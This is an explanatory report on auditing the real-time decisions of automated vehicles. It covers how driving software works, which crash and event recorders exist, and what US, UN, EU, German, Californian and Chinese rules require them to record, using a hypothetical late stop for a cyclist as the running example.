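# Auditing real-time AI decisions in transport

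## How automated vehicles decide, and what an audit asks

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task while engaged, rather than assisting a human driver. Many times a second, it turns sensor data into commands to steer, brake or accelerate. To audit one of those decisions, an outsider has to establish afterwards what the system did, on what inputs, and whether it met its requirements. A system that allows this is auditable. After a driverless car crashes, there is no driver to question, so investigators have to rely on the physical damage, any footage from the street, and whatever the car's designers arranged to record.

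The Autonomous Driving Alliance and the Technical University of Munich illustrated the difficulty with an invented case, the "Molly problem". An unoccupied self-driving vehicle hits a girl called Molly as she crosses a road alone, and there are no eyewitnesses. *Automated driving safety data protocol* (2021), a report from ITU, the UN's telecommunication agency, describes the case. *Explainability and Standards for Connected, Cooperative, Automated Mobility (CCAM)* (Balcombe, 2023) gives the results of a survey about it. Of the respondents, 96% expected the software to recall whether it had detected Molly, 93% expected it to recall when it had identified the risk of a collision, and 98% expected it to recall when it had acted to reduce that risk.

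### One decision cycle

A decision cycle is one pass of the system from sensor input to a driving command. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical sequence. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) collect raw data, and localisation fixes the car's position on a map. Perception turns the data into a list of objects, each with a type, a position and a speed. Prediction forecasts where those objects will move over the next several seconds. Planning generates a path, and control converts it into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes.

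The sensors run at different rates, so the software has to buffer and align their streams before combining them. Cameras typically deliver 30 to 60 images a second, lidar 10 to 20 sweeps and radar 10 to 30, according to *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025).

Saito, Hagura and colleagues (2026), in *An Exposure-Time-Aligned Primary-Path Architecture for Autonomous-Driving ECUs*, measured the time from camera exposure to finished path on a production driving computer from Sony Honda Mobility and Honda. It averaged 296 ms, against a budget of 350 ms. The main software starts a new cycle every 100 ms, and each cycle produces a path of 50 points covering the next five seconds. Successive cycles therefore overlap, and each new path is based on camera images that are already about 300 ms old. The engineers took these measurements in controlled settings and expect more variation in busy traffic.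 The figures also exclude the time that the steering and brakes need to respond. Other designs run faster, such as the research system in *Beyond Planning* (2026), which has a budget of 50 ms per cycle, of which perception takes about 16 ms.

### Separate modules or one network

In a modular pipeline, each stage passes the next a result that a person can read. A recorder can save the object list, the forecasts and the chosen path, and an engineer can look for the stage where the error entered. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) calls this the design's main advantage. Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, remembered the modular approach as "so much easier to debug", as quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*.

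Hand-written rules cope badly with the wide variety of rare situations on real streets, and in 2024, as Nebot and Berrio Perez recount, Tesla replaced its rules with a single neural network that turns camera images into driving commands. A neural network is a mathematical function whose many internal numbers come from training on examples. An end-to-end network like Tesla's gives an auditor much less to read than hand-written rules do. A recorder can save the inputs, the network's version, the output and the internal numbers, but those numbers have no agreed meaning. If the car brakes late, the record shows that it did, but not whether the network missed the hazard or registered it and misjudged it.

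Many current designs lie between the two. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, argues in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that pure end-to-end networks risk failures nobody can explain. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the alternative, in which engineers train the parts together, but the model still produces objects, their attributes and the layout of the road, and a separate onboard layer checks every proposed path. Those outputs are worth recording, but the parts of the model also exchange learned numerical codes, so a cyclist on the object list does not prove that the cyclist influenced the path.

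The Honda computer runs both designs at once. In normal operation, the end-to-end path drives the car, the modular path checks the route and the traffic rules, and a final software step selects between them. Saito and colleagues show a moment from a real drive in which the modular path continued straight while the end-to-end path slowed and turned right. An audit of that moment would need both paths and the selection made between them.

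### Five questions about a late stop

The level of automation determines whether anyone in the car was driving. ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) defines these levels on a scale from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed, but the driver must supervise at all times. At Level 3, the driver may stop driving but must take over on request. At Level 4, nobody needs to be ready to intervene, but the system drives only within a limited area or set of conditions. Level 5 has no such limits. Only systems at Levels 3 to 5 count as automated driving systems (ADS).

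In a hypothetical incident, an unoccupied Level 4 car is travelling along a city street at dusk at 40 km/h when a cyclist pulls out from behind a parked van. The car brakes, but its front corner clips the bicycle and the cyclist breaks a wrist. No airbag fires and nobody else sees the collision. According to the company's data, the perception system began to track an "unknown object" 2.4 seconds before impact and relabelled it "cyclist" at 1.5 seconds, and the car issued the brake command at 0.9 seconds.

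An auditor first establishes who or what was in control. That is easy here because the driver's seat was empty, although a remote operator may have been driving. With a person behind the wheel, control could be the only point in dispute, because a supervised Level 2 system can drive an entire journey and look the same to a bystander as an automated driving system (ADS). *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025) explains that in Great Britain, a record that the ADS was in control would make the company behind it legally liable instead of the person on board.

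The auditor next checks what the system detected and when. The software, running at ten cycles a second, tracked an object for nine cycles before labelling it a cyclist, then took six more to issue the brake command. The first delay suggests a problem in perception and the second a problem in prediction or planning, and an engineer would fix them differently.

The third question is what the system chose and what alternatives it computed. For example, the planner may have computed an earlier, harder stop but ranked it lower to keep the ride smooth. Some end-to-end networks can also provide part of the answer because they score a set of candidate paths, and *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) presents a method for explaining those scores. If the recorder saves only the chosen path, auditors can't review the alternatives.

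The auditor also has to know which software, map and remote instructions the vehicle was using. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes an incident in Austin, Texas, on January 12, 2026. A driverless Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was loading children and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Without a record of that reply, an investigator could mistake the incident for a simple failure of perception. Investigators also need to know which software version the car was running, because a month earlier Waymo had notified the regulator of a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles. They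 need the map version too, because Waymo treats maps as one more input and updates them continuously.

The last question is whether a different decision would have avoided the harm. Investigators can simulate the incident with one thing changed, such as the brake command coming at 2.4 seconds instead of 0.9, but the result depends on assumptions about how the cyclist would have reacted. Salako and Muhammad (2026) point out in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that a safe outcome after braking does not show that braking was necessary, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Investigators can reconstruct that alternative only from data recorded before the intervention.

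A crash in Santa Monica, California, on January 23, 2026, resembles the invented one. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a driverless Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked and struck a nine-year-old who had run out between stopped vehicles. The child had minor injuries. The preliminary account draws on video from a school camera and the car. Video can show that the car braked, but not when its software first tracked the child.

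### Log, trace, explanation, audit

A log is a series of timestamped entries. In the cyclist case, it contains the label "cyclist" and, later, a brake command. A trace links the entries so an auditor can follow the brake command back to the path, object list and camera image behind it, and to the software version and settings that produced it.

The Honda computer tags every piece of data in its main chain with the exposure time of the original camera image. An earlier version of the software stamped later stages with the time it merged the sensor streams, which lost the link to the image. In the cyclist case, if the log dates the label by the image's exposure, ordinary processing could account for about three of the six cycles between label and brake command. If the log dates the label by when perception finished, more of the gap must have another cause.

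An explanation is an account that a person can understand of why the system acted as it did, for example, that the car braked late because its perception system took nine cycles to recognise a cyclist. An explanation can be wrong, so an audit checks it against the record. The audit also compares the car's behaviour with the requirements, which the car may have failed to meet even if the explanation is true.

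### Three kinds of recorder

Three stores of data may survive an incident. The event data recorder (EDR), already common in ordinary cars, records data such as speed and braking for a few seconds around a crash. The data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) records when the ADS was in control and, under newer rules, what it detected and did around an incident. Doherty (2021), a leader of the UN working group on both devices, described its aim as providing data that can establish the cause of a crash and the status of both the system and the driver. The developer log is a much larger record of sensor data and internal software messages that a manufacturer or operator keeps for its own use. Waymo, for example, runs software over its driving logs to find situations that its cars handled poorly.

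| Recorder | What it holds | When it saves | In the cyclist case |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDR | Speed, braking and similar vehicle data | Typically in a crash severe enough to fire the airbags | Probably nothing |
| DSSAD | Dated events such as activation and takeover requests; detailed data around a trigger | At each event, and at a trigger such as a detected collision | Proof that the ADS was in control; the last seconds, if the car registered the impact |
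| Developer log | Sensor data, object lists, paths, software messages | As the company decides | Most of the answers, if the company kept the data |

Chen and Hynd warn that collisions with pedestrians and cyclists may not trigger the EDR, which would leave a gap in its coverage. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*, a summary of UN guidance, divides the DSSAD into dated events and detailed data. A recorder that waits for a collision could miss a case like the Austin school bus, where no crash occurred.

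### Who asks

A crash investigator such as the NTSB looks for the probable cause and issues recommendations to prevent a repeat. It needs the full sequence of events, including the actions of remote staff and other road users. A safety regulator examines a whole fleet, so it needs comparable records from many cars, including their software versions. The US regulator, for example, opened a defect inquiry into the school bus incidents in October 2025. Regulators that approve vehicles in advance also want to check the manufacturer's safety claims against what happens on the road.

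A court has to decide who is responsible, and it needs evidence that neither side can dismiss as altered or incomplete. An insurer can often settle a claim knowing only who was in control, how fast the car was going and when it braked.

Engineers need the most detail, ideally enough to rerun the software on the same inputs. Coarse records can mislead them. Salako and Muhammad found that when a log marks each failure of a safety monitor without distinguishing false alarms from missed hazards, analysts can reach "dangerously optimistic conclusions" even if they try to be cautious.

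### The competition for computing power

Recording and explaining decisions takes computing time, bandwidth and storage that the driving task also needs, and there may be little to spare. In the earlier version of the Honda computer, perception software saturated the processor of one chip, so the engineers had to move the planner to a second chip, and data traffic between the two added unpredictable delay. A badly designed logger would add to the load on the same processors and links.

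Driving gets worse quickly as delay increases. *SWIFT* (2026) tested this by delaying a simulated car's commands by a fixed time. With a delay of 100 ms, the car's driving score was 75.6 and it succeeded on 52% of routes. The score fell to 50.2 at 500 ms and 11.3 at one second, when the car succeeded on fewer than 1% of routes. The experiment shows why engineers try to keep even small delays out of the system, but it exaggerates the effect of a recorder, because each delay also postponed the next decision and a competent logger adds far less than half a second.

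Explanations in words take much longer to produce than log entries. In *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) timed driving models on a workstation graphics card. Compact networks took 63 to 85 ms to produce a plan, whereas vision-language models took from half a second to four seconds. At ten cycles a second, the slowest model would finish about 40 cycles late. Waymo uses a vision-language model for unusual scenes but considers such models too slow for real-time control.

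Storage is the cost that industry disputes most openly. Global rules that the UN adopted in 2026 require every automated vehicle to carry a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) (UN News, 2026). In response, CLEPA, the European suppliers' association, warned in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) that duties to keep non-essential data would inflate storage costs and complicate vehicle designs. Its members would bear some of those costs, but it is fair to ask which data are essential. Chen and Hynd, advising the British government, put that question to collision investigators, who sorted the available data into "must haves" and "nice to haves" before anyone drafted a specification.

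## What the law requires vehicles to record

Lawmakers have set out lists of what a vehicle must record. The oldest cover how an ordinary car moved in the seconds before a crash. Later ones include data that show who was in control. The newest, which the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted on 24 June 2026, also cover the objects the ADS detected and camera images of the road. The hypothetical late stop, in which a driverless car travelling at 40 km/h clips a cyclist at dusk, shows how much of an incident would be recorded under each list.

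### Crash recorders

In the United States, Part 563 of the federal transport rules governs event data recorders (EDRs). Manufacturers don't have to fit one, but a car that has one must record a fixed set of signals. Pocket Law's *Section 563.7 Data elements* reproduces the list as it stood before a recent change. During the impact, the EDR records the change in the car's forward speed, known as delta-V, 100 times a second for up to a quarter of a second. For the five seconds before the impact, it records speed, throttle and braking twice a second. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) also lists the status of the driver's seat belt and the airbag warning lamp, and the time each front airbag took to fire.

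NHTSA (2024), the US vehicle safety regulator, extended the pre-crash recording to 20 seconds at ten samples a second, which raises the number of readings for each signal from about 10 to about 200. After petitions to reconsider the rule, NHTSA (2026) delayed it and set a four-year phase-in from 1 September 2028. The rule will apply to 25% of a manufacturer's vehicles in the first year, 50% in the second, 75% in the third, and all of them from 1 September 2031, according to the testing company TÜV Rheinland (*USA*). During the phase-in, new cars may hold very different amounts of evidence.

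In the late stop, the car issued its brake command 0.9 seconds before impact. An EDR recording at the old rate would show the brakes off one second before impact and on half a second before. At the new rate, it would show when braking began to within about a tenth of a second. The longer recording would also cover the last 222 metres of the approach instead of the last 56, enough to show whether the car had slowed for the row of parked vehicles.

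The EDR would probably save none of this, however, because a collision with a cyclist barely slows a car. Part 563 sets the trigger at a speed change of 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. If a car of 1,800 kg strikes a cyclist and bicycle weighing 90 kg together and carries them along, conservation of momentum gives the car's loss of speed:

Δv = 90 ÷ (1,800 + 90) × 40 km/h ≈ 1.9 km/h

Hard braking during the same 150 milliseconds would slow the car by about another 4 km/h, which still leaves the total below 8 km/h. Without braking, the car would have to hit the cyclist at 168 km/h to reach the threshold. A pedestrian usually weighs less than a cyclist with a bicycle, so hitting one would slow the car even less. The recorder also saves its data when an airbag fires, but airbags protect the people inside the car and rarely fire in collisions with cyclists or pedestrians.

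UN Regulation 160 covers EDRs in passenger cars and light vans in the many countries that apply UN vehicle rules. It uses the same 8 km/h threshold but adds a trigger that applies only to cars with a device that protects pedestrians, such as a bonnet that springs up on impact. The EDR must save its data when the device fires. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, lists a proposed amendment that would clarify the triggers for collisions with pedestrians and cyclists. It also reports that the UN working group on recorders has chosen ten samples a second rather than two for the next version, despite industry objections. That version is scheduled for March 2027, according to the group's timetable in GlobalAutoRegs' *EDR/DSSAD informal group status report to GRVA*.

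The UN text, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, leaves out the vehicle's identification number, its location, information about the driver, and the date and time of the crash. These exclusions protect privacy, but they mean an investigator needs other evidence to link the file to a particular crash. The regulation does not require manufacturers to add a sensor just to supply a signal on the list.

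Even a complete EDR file describes only the car's movement and the state of its safety equipment. It would show that the car in the late stop braked 0.9 seconds before impact, but not that its software had already been tracking an object for 1.5 seconds. Part 563 does not include a signal showing whether an ADS was engaged, so the file might not show whether a person or the ADS was driving.

### A log of dated events

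The first UN rules for a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) were written to settle that question of control. They are part of UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping systems, a Level 3 technology for motorways.

The recorder logs each time the system switches on or off and the reason, such as the driver pressing a button or overriding the system with the steering wheel. It also logs requests for the driver to take over, the start and end of an emergency manoeuvre, detected collisions, EDR triggers, severe failures of the vehicle or the system, and the start of a minimal risk manoeuvre, in which the car stops itself because the driver has not responded. Later amendments added lane changes. Each entry includes the date, the time and a code for the software version.

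The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, adapt this list to cars that may have no driver. Annex II, as published on EUR-Lex, names 17 occurrences:

- activation and deactivation of the ADS
- a request from the ADS to a remote operator, and a request or input from the operator
- the start and end of emergency operation
- a detected collision, and an EDR trigger
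- the start of a minimal risk manoeuvre, and the stop that completes it
- a failure of the ADS, and a failure of the vehicle
- the start, end and abortion of a lane change, and the start and end of an intentional lane crossing

The recorder must keep ordinary lane changes and crossings in memory only if they happened in the 30 seconds before an emergency operation, a detected collision, an aborted lane change or an EDR trigger. For every occurrence, it stores the reason "as appropriate", the date, the time, the GPS position and the software version. In cars and light vans, the data must survive an impact as severe as those in the UN's crash tests, and in every vehicle the data must be retrievable without the main power supply.

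In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules, mainly to add requirements for automated valet parking. It left the list of occurrences unchanged.

For the late stop, an EU recorder would contain an ADS activation from earlier in the journey and no later deactivation, which would show that the ADS was in control. It would probably also contain the start of emergency operation and, if the car registered the impact, a detected collision. The list does not include when the software began to track the cyclist or when it changed the label. An auditor would know that the car reacted late but could not tell whether perception or planning caused the delay.

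The list covers exchanges with remote staff more fully. In the Austin school bus incident, a recorder that met EU rules would have logged the car's query and the assistant's reply as two events, if the assistant counted as a remote operator under those rules. It would not necessarily have kept the content of the reply. The entries would identify the software, but the rules do not require the map version.

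The approval file contains some of the information the recorder lacks. The manufacturer must list every input the ADS uses and describe how each affects its behaviour, and the approval authority must keep this documentation available for at least ten years after production of the vehicle type ends. An auditor could learn from it how the car was designed to respond to a half-hidden cyclist at dusk, but not what the car did in a particular incident.

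### What a clock accurate to one second cannot settle

The EU rules and UN Regulation 157 both require vehicles to record the time in whole seconds, accurate to plus or minus 1.0 second. That is precise enough to show that the ADS was in control throughout a ten-minute stretch of motorway, but it is much less useful for the last few seconds before a crash.

Suppose a Level 3 car travelling at 130 km/h hits a stationary lorry. Its recorder shows that the driver overrode the system at 18:42:07 and that the collision occurred at 18:42:08. Both times come from the same clock, so if the clock is fast or slow, both are off by the same amount. But if the recorder drops fractions of a second, the override could have happened at any point in the second starting at 18:42:07, and the collision at any point in the next second, so the gap between them could be anywhere from almost zero to almost two seconds.

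At 130 km/h, a car travels 72 metres in two seconds. A driver who took the wheel that far from the lorry had some chance to brake or swerve, unlike one who took it at the moment of impact. A court dividing the blame would want to know which happened, but the record is consistent with both.

When two entries share a timestamp, the EU rules require the record to show which came first, so an auditor could still establish whether the driver took over before the collision.

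Comparing the car's record with another clock is harder, because the car's clock error no longer cancels out. If a traffic signal's log shows that it turned red at 18:42:07.5, and the car records a collision in the junction at 18:42:08, the permitted error alone means the collision could have happened at any time between 18:42:07 and 18:42:09. Investigators therefore cannot tell from the two records whether the light was red at the time.

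The three key moments in the late stop came 2.4, 1.5 and 0.9 seconds before impact. Even if the law required a timestamp for each, timestamps in whole seconds would span only two or three consecutive values. The record would not show that the software took nine decision cycles to recognise a cyclist and six more to brake.

Under the EU rules, if a crash is severe enough to trigger the EDR, an investigator who reads out the EDR can also retrieve the ADS occurrences from at least the last 30 seconds before the trigger. To protect privacy, each occurrence is shown with its offset from the trigger instead of a date and clock time. The offsets make the two sets of data easier to line up, but the rules don't require them to be more accurate.

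Storage also limits the log. A footnote in the EU rules recommends room for 2,500 timestamps, for six months of use, and Regulation 157 gives the same figures. That allows about 14 entries a day. A driverless taxi that made 50 entries a day would fill the memory in 50 days. The recorder would then overwrite the oldest entries first, unless other law required the operator to keep them available for longer.

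### The rules of June 2026

The forum adopted two texts on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The first, UN Regulation 185, belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. It covers cars, buses and goods vehicles of every size, as well as some light four-wheeled vehicles. The second, Global Technical Regulation 26, belongs to a separate 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

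Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to governments on 30 July 2026, which opened a six-month period for objections. The regulation will take effect when that period ends, around 30 January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the agreement's parties object.

Regulation 26 has no such date, because it takes effect only through national law. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each party should begin a process to bring some or all of the text into its own rules, but it may decline if it notifies the forum in writing and gives its reasons. In *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, the lawyers Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026) expect Canada to update its safety standards in the coming years.

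Both texts rely less on tests with fixed pass marks than older vehicle rules do. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group, whose account appears in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, said they rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and its monitoring of vehicles in service. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough. Recorded data matter more under this approach because incidents on the road are one of the few ways an authority can find out that the argument was wrong.

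#### Events and time series

According to the guidance that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, the dated events include the activation and deactivation of each automated feature, and any exit from the operational design domain (the roads, weather and other conditions for which the manufacturer designed the system). They also include fallback responses, in which the ADS hands over to a person or brings the vehicle to a safer state. Chen and Hynd add detected collisions and severe system failures to the entries that help investigators reconstruct the sequence of an incident.

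Recording the exit from the design domain is a useful addition. The EU's 17 occurrences have no separate entry for it, although the record of a minimal risk manoeuvre might give it as the reason. If the company in the late stop had approved its car only for daylight, an entry marking the exit at dusk would show that the ADS had detected that it was outside its domain. A missing entry would suggest that the ADS had not detected this, or that the company had defined the domain's boundary differently.

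When a trigger such as a collision occurs, the recorder also saves time-series data, which are repeated readings of the same quantities over time. These include the vehicle's motion and information from its sensors. If an event log shows that emergency braking began and a collision followed, the time series could show how hard the car braked in between.

#### Detected objects and images

Detected objects are the most important addition for auditors, who can use them to begin establishing what the ADS detected and when, without relying on the manufacturer's logs. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and Britain proposed wording on detected objects and on the precision of each recorded quantity, and that the UN working group approved definitions in February 2026.

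An object list contains only what the software detected, so an auditor also needs an independent view of the road. The drafters added one late in the process. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes an April 2026 correction that requires visual images from 7 seconds before a trigger to 7 seconds after it. GlobalAutoRegs lists the same change to the global technical regulation in May, when the drafters also removed the brackets marking the wording as unsettled.

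In the late stop, seven seconds of images would begin when the car was about 78 metres from the point of impact. The images would show when the cyclist came out from behind the van, and the object data would show when the ADS began to track something there. If the cyclist was already visible at 3.0 seconds, the perception system took 0.6 seconds to detect them. If the cyclist emerged at 2.5 seconds, detection was almost immediate, and an investigator would look for the fault in what happened after it. An investigator could not distinguish these two cases using the EDR or the older event logs.

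How much the images show depends on their resolution, which was still in dispute the day after the vote. Autonomous Vehicle Tech Expo's *DSSAD image resolution for ADS incident investigation* (2026), the programme for a 25 June session in Stuttgart, called it an unresolved question in the international discussions. At 2.4 seconds before impact, the cyclist was about 27 metres ahead. At that distance, a camera with a 60-degree view would show a 1.7-metre-tall person about 39 pixels high in an image 640 pixels wide, and about 117 pixels high in one 1,920 pixels wide. At dusk, the lower-resolution image might not show which way the cyclist was looking or whether the bicycle had a light.

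The same programme expects the visual record to consist mainly of camera images, partly because of the volume of data. If an ADS also relies on lidar and radar, the record would then contain only part of what it sensed. An engineer would still need the developer log to rerun the software on its original inputs.

#### Triggers and storage

The car saves the detailed data only if its sensors register a collision, and the late stop might not trigger this. A light contact at the front corner may produce sensor readings much like those from a bump in the road. In *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), the industry bodies OICA and CLEPA call several of the existing EDR triggers for lorries and buses unreliable signs of a crash.

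Incidents without a collision are a bigger gap. The working group left near misses to a second phase, and in March 2026 its members were still asking how to define the term and what recording them would contribute to safety. In a case like the Austin school bus incident, the log would show that the ADS was active, but unless something else triggered the recorder, it would not save images of the bus or a list of the objects around it.

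The data may be stored on the vehicle or elsewhere, such as on a company's servers. In either case, draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* calls for them to be readily available through an interface that follows a public standard. Storing the data on a server protects them from a fire in the car, but a severe crash can cut the connection before they are sent. In February, the working group agreed on wording about power and communication failures. It postponed deciding what a conventional EDR should record in an automated vehicle until it had studied the overlap with the DSSAD.

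### China, Germany and California

China's mandatory standard for these recorders, GB 44497-2024, took effect on 1 January 2026, a year ahead of Regulation 185. Like the UN rules, it requires both dated events and data from the period around an incident. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), China's representative told UN delegates in January 2026 that a national regulation based on the draft global text would contain additional and more detailed provisions.

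Under Germany's Road Traffic Act, a car with a driver who can hand over control must store the position and time whenever control passes between the driver and the system, the system asks the driver to take over, or the system develops a technical fault. For driverless vehicles, the act lists 13 kinds of data that the vehicle's keeper must store, including position, speed, acceleration, software version, weather conditions, the quality of the network connection and any commands sent from outside.

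German law requires the keeper of a driverless vehicle to store these data when a remote supervisor intervenes, when the vehicle makes an unplanned lane change or swerve, when its operation is disrupted, and in conflicts such as accidents and near misses. It already covers the near misses that the UN working group postponed. It could also cover a close pass of a school bus, although its list of required data has no equivalent of the UN's detected objects.

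California's Vehicle Code requires an autonomous vehicle in public use to have a separate mechanism that stores sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision with another vehicle, an object or a person. The data must be read-only and last for three years. The law sets no minimum change in speed, so the collision with the cyclist would count. The required data also covers more than four times as long before the impact as the UN's images do.

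An engineer needs sensor data to rerun the software, and neither the German list nor the EU's requires them. California's law does, but it does not define which sensors or what level of detail it means, and it does not mention the software's results. An auditor could see what was in front of the car but would have to find out from the manufacturer how the ADS had interpreted it.

### Voluntary standards

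Engineering bodies have drawn up more detailed, voluntary lists for manufacturers. SAE International's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (J3197, 2021) sets out a minimum set of data and a common file format to supplement the EDR. With a common format, investigators would not have to learn a new one for every manufacturer.

IEEE standard 1616.1 (IEEE, 2023) defines data for automated driving at Levels 3 to 5 and describes how different users would use them. It also lists the EDR and DSSAD data for cars and light vans in one place, and includes a method for locking the diagnostic port used to read a vehicle's data. Such standards are voluntary unless a regulation or contract makes them binding.

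### The options that the planner rejected

If the planner ranked a harder stop below a smoother one during the late stop, the company could correct that fault across its fleet. An auditor would need the rejected path and its score to find the fault.

The EU's list of occurrences does not include the candidate paths a vehicle's software considered, and neither do the American crash recorder rules or Regulation 157. Published summaries of the June 2026 rules list events, vehicle motion, detected objects and images, but not candidate paths. German law comes closest to requiring such a record. When a driverless vehicle there cannot continue within the traffic rules, it can propose an alternative manoeuvre to a remote supervisor, and the keeper must store how often and when the supervisor approved one. This requirement does not cover options that the software discarded.

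According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan wants UN members to explore explainability as a basis for finding and correcting the root causes of incidents, and to discuss regulatory responses that could include amending Regulation 185. This could lead to a stronger rule, but for now the rejected paths are available only if the company chose to keep them in its developer log.

The table compares the main rules. "Not listed" means that published summaries of the June 2026 rules do not mention the item.

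| Rule | Who or what was in control | What the ADS detected | What it did | Options it rejected | Software, map and remote instructions | Data for simulating another decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Part 563 | No | No | Speed, throttle, braking | No | No | 5 seconds of motion, rising to 20 |
| UN Regulation 157 | Yes, to about a second | No | Start and end of emergency manoeuvres | No | Software version only | Very little |
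| EU 2022/1426 | Yes, to about a second | No | Emergency operation; some lane changes | No | Software version; remote messages as events; no map version | Position and order of events |
| UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26 | Yes | Objects and images around a trigger | Vehicle motion and fallback responses | Not listed | Not listed | Motion, objects and 14 seconds of images |
| Germany, driverless vehicles | Yes | Weather, but no list of objects | Speed and acceleration | Only the number and times of alternatives a supervisor approved | Software version and outside commands; no map version | Motion and position, including in near misses |
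| California Vehicle Code | Applies only in autonomous mode | Sensor data, but not the software's results | Only what the sensor data reveal | No | No | At least 30 seconds of sensor data before a collision |

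## Choosing the signals, sampling rates and triggers

The data required by most of the legal lists would only partly explain the late stop. An engineer who wants to go beyond them has to choose which signals to record, how often to read each one, and which events should make the recorder save its data permanently. Vehicles produce far more data than they can store, so the engineer also has to consider how much storage each choice uses.

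### From questions to signals

TRL, the British transport research company that published Chen and Hynd's advice, developed a method for choosing signals while the UN rules were still in draft. Collision investigators first ranked the available data, as Chen and Hynd describe. The team then wrote a specification for each priority item, balancing its value to an investigator against the burden on manufacturers of recording it, and reviewed international standards to confirm that vehicles could supply it. Finally, TRL built a framework for reading the data together, so that an investigator can compare what the ADS planned to do, what it did, and what the manufacturer had claimed about its safety. The team also wrote plausible incidents to show why a reconstruction would need each item.

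An engineer can test a list of signals against the late stop by removing one signal at a time. Without the brake command, an auditor could see from the brake pressure that the car slowed late, but not whether the software decided late or the brakes responded slowly. The auditor would also need the history of the object's labels to separate the nine cycles spent recognising the cyclist from the six that followed.

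| Audit question | Signals | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what was in control? | ADS mode, driver inputs, remote commands | At each change |
| What did the system detect, and when? | Object list with labels, positions and speeds, and the exposure time of the source image | Every decision cycle |
| What did it choose, and what did it reject? | Candidate paths and their scores, the chosen path, brake and steering commands | Every decision cycle |
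| Which software, map and instructions did it use? | Version codes, settings, the content of remote messages | At the start of each trip and at each change |
| Would another decision have avoided the harm? | Vehicle motion; sensor data | Motion 10 to 100 times a second; sensor data around a trigger |

TRL started from data that vehicles already have, which keeps the list realistic. That approach can miss results that the software computes and immediately discards, such as the scores of rejected paths. An engineer who starts from the audit questions is more likely to include them.

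### What two readings a second can hide

The natural sampling rate for the software's outputs is once per decision cycle, because a slower recorder skips decisions and a faster one stores the same result twice. If a recorder saved the object list only twice a second, the 0.6 seconds between the label "cyclist" and the brake command would appear as either 0.5 or 1.0 seconds.

The same problem affects the brake signal in a crash recorder (EDR). At 2 Hz, or two readings a second, these three events can produce identical records:

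| What the brake did | Readings at 2 Hz | Readings at 10 Hz |
|---|---|---|
| On for 0.6 seconds | On, on | Six on |
| On for 1.0 seconds | On, on | Ten on |
| On for 0.4 seconds, off for 0.3, on for 0.3 | On, on | Four on, three off, three on |

At 2 Hz, an investigator who sees two "on" readings with "off" on either side knows only that the braking lasted between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds, and may not notice that it stopped and started again between readings. At 10 Hz, the investigator could tell that a one-second brake application lasted between 0.9 and 1.1 seconds. One reason NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) gives for the higher rate is that a 2 Hz recorder can entirely miss a brake press or steering reversal that lasts less than half a second.

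A higher sampling rate does not solve every timing problem. Under the American rule, a reading labelled one second before the crash may come from any moment between 1.1 seconds before it and the crash itself. The recorder also does not synchronise its signals with one another. At 10 Hz, an investigator can measure the length of a braking event to about a tenth of a second but still be unsure how long before the impact it began.

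In their objections to NHTSA, manufacturers and suppliers said that some recorders would need more memory, more backup power and a new processor. The EDR often shares these parts with the airbag controller, so engineers have to show that the extra recording does not delay an airbag. A suppliers' association said its members need 18 months to deliver a validated update and another 18 to test and certify it. Carmakers warned that some companies might switch the recorder off, which American law allows.

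NHTSA replied that some manufacturers already record at 5 or 10 Hz, and that a recorder with about 1,600 bytes for pre-crash data could hold the three required signals for 20 seconds at 10 Hz, which is 600 readings at under three bytes each. Critics had also faulted the agency's supporting study for using old data recorded once a second, since a driver can press the brake several times within a second. NHTSA answered that this criticism supported faster sampling.

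The UN working group had a similar argument in March 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, regulators wanted 10 Hz for reconstructing accidents, industry objected that it would be burdensome to implement, and the group chose 10 Hz. But GlobalAutoRegs' *Subgroup on EDR* (2026) reports that in June the disputed sampling rates were still in square brackets, which the UN uses to mark unsettled text.

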